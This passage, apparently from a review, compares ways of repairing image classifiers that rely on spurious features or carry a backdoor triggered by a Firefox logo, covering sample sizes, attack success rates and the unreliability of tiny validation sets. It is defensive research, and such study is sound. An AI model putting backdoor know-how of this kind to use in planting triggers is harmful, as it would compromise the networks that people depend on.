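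Delzer and Bender suggest another reason for DFR's failure on Squares: changing only the final layer may not be enough when the relevant features are simple and easier to separate in earlier layers. But in their own comparison, CFKD also retrained only the final layer of the same starting network, and it reached 94.5%. The frozen layers must therefore have contained a usable measure of the square's brightness, and DFR lacked suitable images.

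Severe imbalance alone doesn't make DFR fail either. In Waterbirds, the smallest group makes up 1.2% of the training images, close to the 1% in the symmetric datasets here, yet DFR reached 92.9% worst-group accuracy. It used many more images there, all held out from training, and a network pretrained on ImageNet. Any of these could explain the better result.

### From one pair to 20 examples

Yang and colleagues varied the number of examples used to repair networks with a backdoor triggered by a Firefox logo. The table gives the attack success rate after each repair.

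| Repair | Examples | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.9% | 87.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 1 | 73.1% | 79.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 10 | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 13.2% | 21.9% |
| Switching off units | 20 | 12.2% | 13.8% |
| P-ClArC | 20 | 6.2% | 8.1% |
| A-ClArC | 20 | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| Rewriting, chosen layer | 1 | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Rewriting, chosen layer | 20 | 0.3% | 0.1% |

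Rewriting with one pair beat every other method with 20 examples. This is the best evidence for few-example repair, because the comparison uses the same networks, trigger and measure throughout. P-ClArC also lowered overall accuracy by more than 3.5 points on both datasets, a larger drop than rewriting caused with one pair.

However, 20 examples is still a small dataset. Increasing the number of examples from ten to 20 cut the attack success rate after fine-tuning by 56% on CIFAR-10 and 35% on ImageNet. If every further ten examples cut it by the same proportion, fine-tuning would match one-pair rewriting at about 50 examples on CIFAR-10 and 80 on ImageNet. Two points are a weak basis for extrapolation, but they suggest that rewriting may save a repairer dozens of examples rather than thousands. The fine-tuning was also restricted to the last convolutional layer.

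When the logo was a spurious feature, more examples did not help fine-tuning in the same way. Yang and colleagues put the logo on many training images of one class without changing their labels, then measured how much more accurate the model was on images of that class with the logo than without it. On CIFAR-10, the gap was 5.6 points before repair. Fine-tuning widened it to 11.4 points with ten examples and 10.7 with 20, while rewriting reduced it to 1.9 points with one pair and 0.1 with 20. On ImageNet, the gap stayed at 10.4 points after fine-tuning with either number of examples, while rewriting reduced it to 4.2 points with one pair and 2.1 with 20.

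The difference probably comes from the information each method uses from an example. A backdoored network misclassifies images with the trigger, so fine-tuning on correct labels can fix those errors. Here the logo goes with the correct class and the network is nearly always right, so labels give fine-tuning little to correct. Rewriting instead compares activations, which differ between the two images of a pair even when the predicted class is the same.

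On the skin lesions, fine-tuning with 10 examples reduced the accuracy gap between images with and without coloured patches from 26 points to 21, and fine-tuning with 20 reduced it to 11.5. But going from 10 examples to 20 also lowered accuracy on images without patches from 62% to 53%.

### More images that never show the defect

Linhardt and colleagues compared repair methods when only clean images are available, giving each method 25, 50, 200, 500 or 700 images per class. They then tested the repaired network on images with and without the artefact. Their own method, PCA-EGEM, suppresses features that the available images don't use. It usually worked against the artefact even with small samples. Larger samples mainly helped preserve accuracy on clean images.

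The scaling factor c = E[a²] / (E[a²] + λ) explains why. If a useful unit responds to one image in a hundred, a random sample of 25 images has a 78% chance of containing none that activate it. Then E[a²] is zero, and the method switches the unit off. With 700 images, the chance is below 0.1%. PCA-EGEM scales directions instead of units, but it has the same problem with useful directions that the sample doesn't cover.

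There were two exceptions, the digits with corner pixels and cartons against envelopes, where accuracy got worse as the sample grew, both with and without the artefact. For both, the permitted 5% loss of accuracy was already too generous, so Linhardt and colleagues suspect that the sample size changed the strength of the repair as well as the information available to it.

Fine-tuning gained the most from extra images and was among the weakest methods when there were few. On the digits, it needed more than 200 images per class to reach 90% accuracy with the artefact present, while every other method reached that level with 25. The backdoor results follow the same pattern, although the defects and repairs are quite different. Fine-tuning can change every weight in a network, and a small sample constrains few of those changes.

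### What the number of examples leaves out

The next table lists what these repairs used in the experiments. The numbers for the methods in Delzer and Bender's comparison are for the symmetric datasets.

| Method | Images for the repair itself | Other data or help | How the repairer chose settings or when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 1 to 20 defective images | A clean version of each; activation statistics that include defective images | Overall accuracy after each round |
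| PCA-EGEM | 25 to 700 clean images per class | A user's approval of the network's predictions and heat maps | Accuracy on a fifth of the clean images |
| DFR | 32 | Group labels | 200 validation images with group labels |
| Group DRO | 800 | Group labels | The same 200 |
| P-ClArC and RR-ClArC | 400 from one class for the direction, 8 of them from a rare group | Group labels; fine-tuning on the training set | The same 200 |
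| CFKD | 800 | An image generator; a teacher trained on balanced data | The teacher's verdicts on altered validation images |

The accuracy check is probably the largest hidden data requirement of rewriting. Yang and colleagues allowed the repair of a backdoor to lower overall accuracy by at most 3%. Suppose an edit changes 4% of predictions from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right, a net loss of 3 points. Measuring that loss to within about a point, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 2,000 labelled images. Estimating the activation statistics also takes many images, though they don't need labels. For a layer with 512 inputs, the matrix C has 131,328 distinct entries, far too many to estimate well from one image.

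Neither drawback matters much to a company repairing its own network, because the company already has plenty of ordinary images. Both matter to someone who has downloaded a network and has little data. For that person, a one-pair repair without an accuracy check could be risky, because a single pair can't show whether the repair has made the network worse on other images.

CFKD's hidden data came through its teacher, which had learned from a version of the data with equal groups. The generator added no new photographs, because Delzer and Bender trained it on the same biased images as the network. DFR did not have the equal-group data, and the ranking might well have been different if it had.

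Delzer and Bender justify the teacher as a stand-in for a human expert, who could recognise images from the rare groups without a balanced dataset. This is reasonable for smiles and hair colour, but a person would need more than five and a half hours to judge all the altered images at five seconds each. Delzer and Bender generated 4,000 of them, four for each of the 1,000 originals. Bender and colleagues also describe an automatic teacher that checks whether an alteration changed a meaningful part of the image, but it needs masks that mark those parts.

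### Choosing settings with two validation images

Repair methods have settings that must be chosen, such as which layer to change or how strong a penalty to apply. Delzer and Bender chose the settings for every method except CFKD by average group accuracy on the validation set, which had only four images from rare groups in the symmetric datasets.

One rare image changes the average over the four groups by 12.5 points, while one of the 98 images in a common group changes it by about 0.26, so a rare image counts as much as 49 common ones. The comparison between settings therefore depends almost entirely on four images.

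A repaired network that classifies half of the images in the rare groups correctly has a 1 in 16 chance of classifying all four validation images correctly. P-ClArC had 156 possible configurations, combining 13 layers, two classes from which to compute the direction, two ways of computing it and three ways of summarising activations. If every configuration produced a network this mediocre, about ten would get all four images right on average. A much better network, correct on 90% of the rare images, would misclassify at least one of the four about a third of the time, and would then rank below the mediocre networks that got all four right by chance.

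The standard error of the average group accuracy leads to the same conclusion. It is about 12.5 points for a network that gets half the rare images right. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 78 validation images in each rare group, nearly ten times the eight available for training.

In the experiments, validation accuracy consistently overestimated test accuracy for P-ClArC and RR-ClArC. On the asymmetric hair-colour images, projecting after the first layer gave the best validation accuracy, but layer 6 worked best on the test images. On symmetric Squares, three RR-ClArC settings tied for the best validation accuracy, so Delzer and Bender reported the average of the three. On Follicles, P-ClArC scored 76.6% with the settings they selected. It would have scored 81.1% if they had computed its direction from the difference of averages and kept everything else the same. That 4.5-point gain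 is larger than the gap between P-ClArC and RR-ClArC in the results table.

DFR and Group DRO were less exposed to this problem because they had few settings to choose from. With so few validation images, fixing the settings in advance or choosing a method with very few may work better than searching hundreds of combinations.

Earlier studies of spurious features mostly avoided the problem by using better validation data. Kirichenko and colleagues note that competing methods used validation sets with many images from the rare groups, and Linhardt and colleagues note that even methods that train without group labels use them for tuning. The published accuracies of these methods are therefore probably higher than someone without such data could achieve.

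PCA-EGEM can be tuned without images of the defect, but tuning it on a tiny sample is also crude. With 25 images in each of two classes, a fifth of the data is ten images. One error lowers accuracy by 10 points, so a 5% allowance has the same effect as allowing no drop in accuracy.

### Results that don't belong in one ranking

These studies don't show that one-pair rewriting works better than the other methods. Its 1.3% attack success rate was measured on a fixed logo, while the 79.6% average group accuracy was measured on watermarks of varying boldness, and neither study measured both.

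Even on the same kind of image, a good repair can lower accuracy in one test and raise it in another. In Yang and colleagues' skin-lesion test, coloured patches raised accuracy because they appeared on benign lesions and made the network predict "benign", so a good repair should lower accuracy on images with patches. Linhardt and colleagues pasted a patch onto test images of every class, which lowered accuracy, so a good repair should raise it.

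Waterbirds comes closest to a direct comparison between few examples and many. Yang and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy from 62.9% to 69.2% with ten examples, while their Group DRO baseline, which used the entire training set, reached only 63.6%. That baseline was probably poorly tuned, because Group DRO had reached over 84% on Waterbirds in its original paper. DFR's 92.9% is also far above the result from ten examples. The studies used different networks, and DFR's started 12 points higher, so part of the difference doesn't come from the number of images. But the different networks alone can't easily explain a final gap of almost 24 points, and larger datasets very probably have a real advantage for repairing defects that involve backgrounds.
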